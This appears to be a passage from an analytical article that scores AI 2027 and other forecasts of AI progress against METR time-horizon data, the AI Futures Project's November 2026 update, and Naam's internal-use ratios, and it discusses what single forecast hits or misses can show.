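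The published line clearly failed, but it had not come from the simulation. After titotal questioned it, Lifland plotted the simulation runs that, like the scenario, reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, and agreed that the published line didn't represent them. One of the scenario's authors told tdko that the line was a simplified version, apologised, and said it was reasonable to judge the project by it. That is fair, since the line was what most readers saw.

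AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) scored both versions. Time horizons at 80% had advanced at 0.66 times the pace of the published line, so progress forecast to take two months took about three. They had advanced at 1.04 times the pace of a typical simulation run that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, though this figure includes an adjustment for METR's new task set. On the December figures, even a constant 4.5-month doubling time would have been too fast, predicting a one-hour horizon by the release of Claude Opus 4.5.

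The same scenario was more accurate on some measures than others. It predicted that the top score on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best AI model reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. Averaging across categories, the AI Futures Project put the overall pace at about 65% of the scenario's. A simple average of the individual predictions gives 75%, but nearly half of those predictions were about compute.

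### The update of November 2026

The AI Futures Project's forecasts moved later during 2025. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), its December revision, reports dates roughly three to five years later than those in the April simulation. In February 2026 the project calculated that, at 65% of the scenario's pace, the period from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in compute and staff, it put the period between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

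On 10 November 2026 Lifland and colleagues reversed direction and moved their forecasts earlier. The 1.7-fold speed-up from AI that they inferred from METR's assessment of Anthropic came five months earlier than in *AI 2027*, and had less than a 4% chance under even their most aggressive August forecast. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if no one deliberately slows development. By this they mean that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than all its AI. In August the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%.

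They used several methods:

| What they extrapolated | Curve | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste (skill at choosing what to investigate) | Straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Research speed-up per ECI point | Straight line for the rate of increase | July or December 2027 |
| Automation of research tasks at Anthropic | Trend extended | Late 2027 |
| Staff's own estimates of productivity gains | Exponential | Mid-2028 |
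| Simulated research taste, with feedback from automation | Runs matching the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The first four methods leave out any further acceleration from automation, yet their dates differ by up to a year. Much of that spread comes from which quantity each method extrapolates. Adding feedback to the extrapolation of research taste brings the date forward by five to seven months. Part of that difference comes from the starting point, because the simulated AI usually has better research taste in September 2026 than the simple extrapolation assumes. When the milestone is only a year away, the growth rate has little time to change, so the measured starting level matters more than it would in a ten-year forecast.

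The agreement among the methods is weaker support than it looks, because several use information from the same company and METR's assessment was the largest single influence on the new forecasts.

The procedure behind the February date was also unusual. Lifland and colleagues kept their existing simulation and discarded every run that didn't match the 1.7-fold speed-up, which left runs with parameters that had been very unlikely in the simulation. This is a valid way to update if the simulation is right and the world happens to match one of its rare runs. But a result that had a 4% chance may also mean that the simulation is wrong, in which case the remaining runs still contain the mistake. Lifland and colleagues looked for an explanation but found no firm answer. When they also required the speed-up to have been only 1.2-fold in May, the forecast moved later.

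The uncertainty in the 1.7 estimate also matters. If a speed-up of at least that size had a prior probability of 4%, the evidence would have to be 24 times as likely with such a speed-up as without it to raise that probability to 50%. METR's own range for Anthropic's pace was wide, so someone who had trusted the August simulation could reasonably have revised their forecast less.

A 1.7-fold speed-up in overall progress is ahead of *AI 2027*, whose 1.9-fold speed-up by the end of 2026 applied only to software research. The April simulation averaged the speed of software research with that of compute growth, which AI didn't accelerate, so a 1.9-fold speed-up in software research would speed up overall progress only 1.45-fold. By the same arithmetic, a 1.7-fold speed-up in overall progress would require software research to be 2.4 times as fast.

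### Shorter time horizons inside OpenAI and Google

Eleven days after that update, Naam (2026) argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that time horizons on real work are far shorter than the benchmarks suggest. Naam used data that OpenAI and Google had released on their internal use of AI. For comparison, Naam used the same models' ECI scores to estimate their time horizons on METR's tests. At 80% success, these benchmark estimates were 33 times the time horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times the one inside Google. *AI 2027* was off by a factor of more than 110 for both.

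For the most capable AI model on 1 September, the same conversion gave 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal 80% time horizon (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

Naam's ratios of 33 and 41 equal 5.0 and 5.4 doublings. If the gap stayed constant and time horizons doubled every 3.6 months, real work would follow the benchmark's curve about a year and a half later. METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks, and warns that an 8-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do a professional's 8-hour day. Naam's ratios are a good reason not to read METR's chart as a forecast for ordinary work, but they don't show that its trend is wrong.

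Naam also claims that OpenAI's internal 80% time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart implied. This is a greater challenge because the delay would keep getting longer if the slower growth continued. But METR's latest trend implies only 1.1 doublings in four months. With an error of half a doubling at each end, the estimated growth rate would have a standard error of 2.1 doublings a year. OpenAI's data would have to be considerably more precise than METR's to establish a slowdown in so short a time.

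One of the three reader objections that Naam lists is that the ECI may not be the ideal measure. Converting it to a time horizon adds error, but the conversion would have to be wrong by five doublings to remove the gap. Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. That can't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, because Naam compared each company's AI models with benchmark estimates for the same models. Such a lead could still matter for forecasts about Anthropic's own research, but Naam says the company has published too little about that research.

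The remaining objection, that some real tasks are impossible, could explain much more. METR tries to remove broken tasks from its set, but a company's employees may ask for things that no one could deliver. If an AI model had the same success curve as Claude Opus 4.6, with a steepness β of 0.6, but 15% of its tasks were impossible, its 80% time horizon would fall to a tenth of its former length. If 18% were impossible, the 80% time horizon would fall by a factor of 46, more than the gap Naam found, while the 50% time horizon would only halve. Comparing 50% time horizons would therefore be a good test of this explanation. But a fixed share of impossible tasks wouldn't slow growth, so it doesn't explain Naam's other claim.

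### Later dates and different milestones

Some forecasters expect much slower change. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate published by podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on 27 November 2026, researcher Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation, but also about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

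The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the economic effects of AI to take decades. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products, which depends on how fast people and organisations can change. Rapid automation across many industries would contradict this view, but month-long time horizons in 2027 would not.

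The table compares the main dates. Unless it gives a range, each is a median or central estimate.

| Forecast | Published | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, seven-month doubling time | March 2025 | Month-long tasks | By 2030 |
| Lifland, time-horizon method | April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2027 |
| Lifland, all evidence | April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2030 |
| Moss, log-quadratic curve | 2026 | 125-year tasks | December 2029 |
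| Moss, exponential curve | 2026 | 125-year tasks | July 2032 |
| Lifland and colleagues, all methods | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | February 2027 to mid-2028 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 |

Only Moss's two dates isolate the effect of the choice of curve, which is about two and a half years. Erdil's forecast and the one by Lifland and colleagues are more than a decade apart, but that gap includes the time from automating AI research to automating everything else. Two people could agree on METR's trend and on when AI will replace AI researchers, and still disagree by ten years about when it will automate the rest of the economy.

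### What one hit or miss shows

The accelerating line missed by 2.9 doublings at the end of 2025, which is strong evidence against that line but almost none against superexponential growth in general. Suppose the 80% time horizon had started at 15 minutes with a doubling time of 7.5 months (METR's long-run estimate at that reliability), and each doubling took 10% less time than the last. By the release of Claude Opus 4.5, it would have reached 34.8 minutes, compared with 34.5 minutes under steady exponential growth. The accelerating version would still become infinite in 2031.

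An early forecast that proves correct is equally weak evidence. Six months after the worked series ends, the exponential and log-quadratic curves are only 0.8 doublings apart. If the next AI model arrives then and falls exactly on the exponential curve, the odds shift towards exponential growth by only 3.6 to 1, even if the analyst fixed both forecasts beforehand.

The same AI model can also be above trend on one measure and below trend on another. Claude Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon was one doubling above METR's seven-month line, which suggested that progress had sped up. Its 80% time horizon was a third of a doubling below the corresponding long-run line, which suggested that progress had slowed slightly. METR explained that Opus 4.5 did relatively well on longer tasks, which made its success curve flatter. A forecaster who had predicted only one of these time horizons could have drawn the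 wrong conclusion about both.

Vague wording makes forecasts even harder to score. *2025 in AI predictions* records a forecast by Julian Schrittwieser that AI models would be able to work autonomously for full eight-hour days by mid-2026. Claude Opus 4.6's METR time horizon passed eight hours in February at 50% success, but was only 1 hour 10 minutes at 80%. The forecast could also refer to how long the AI itself keeps working, which the time horizon doesn't measure.

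Even a precise forecast can look wrong or nearly right depending on the tests used. Lifland and Jurkovic's first doubling time was 4.5 months (137 days). METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time since 2023 of 165 days on the old tasks and 131 on the new ones, so 137 days looks too fast by the first estimate and slightly too slow by the second. METR's two estimates use somewhat different lists of AI models, but METR attributes the change to shifts in its measurements. GPT-5's measured time horizon, for example, rose by 55%.

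*AI 2027* may soon be too fast on one measure and too slow on another again. A typical run of its simulation at the scenario's pace reaches an 80% time horizon of about 120 hours (three working weeks) by the end of 2026. At METR's latest pace, Naam's benchmark estimate of 26.7 hours in September would grow to about 58 hours by then. The scenario would then be about one doubling, or nearly four months, too fast on time horizons, while Lifland and colleagues consider it five months too slow on the acceleration of AI research.
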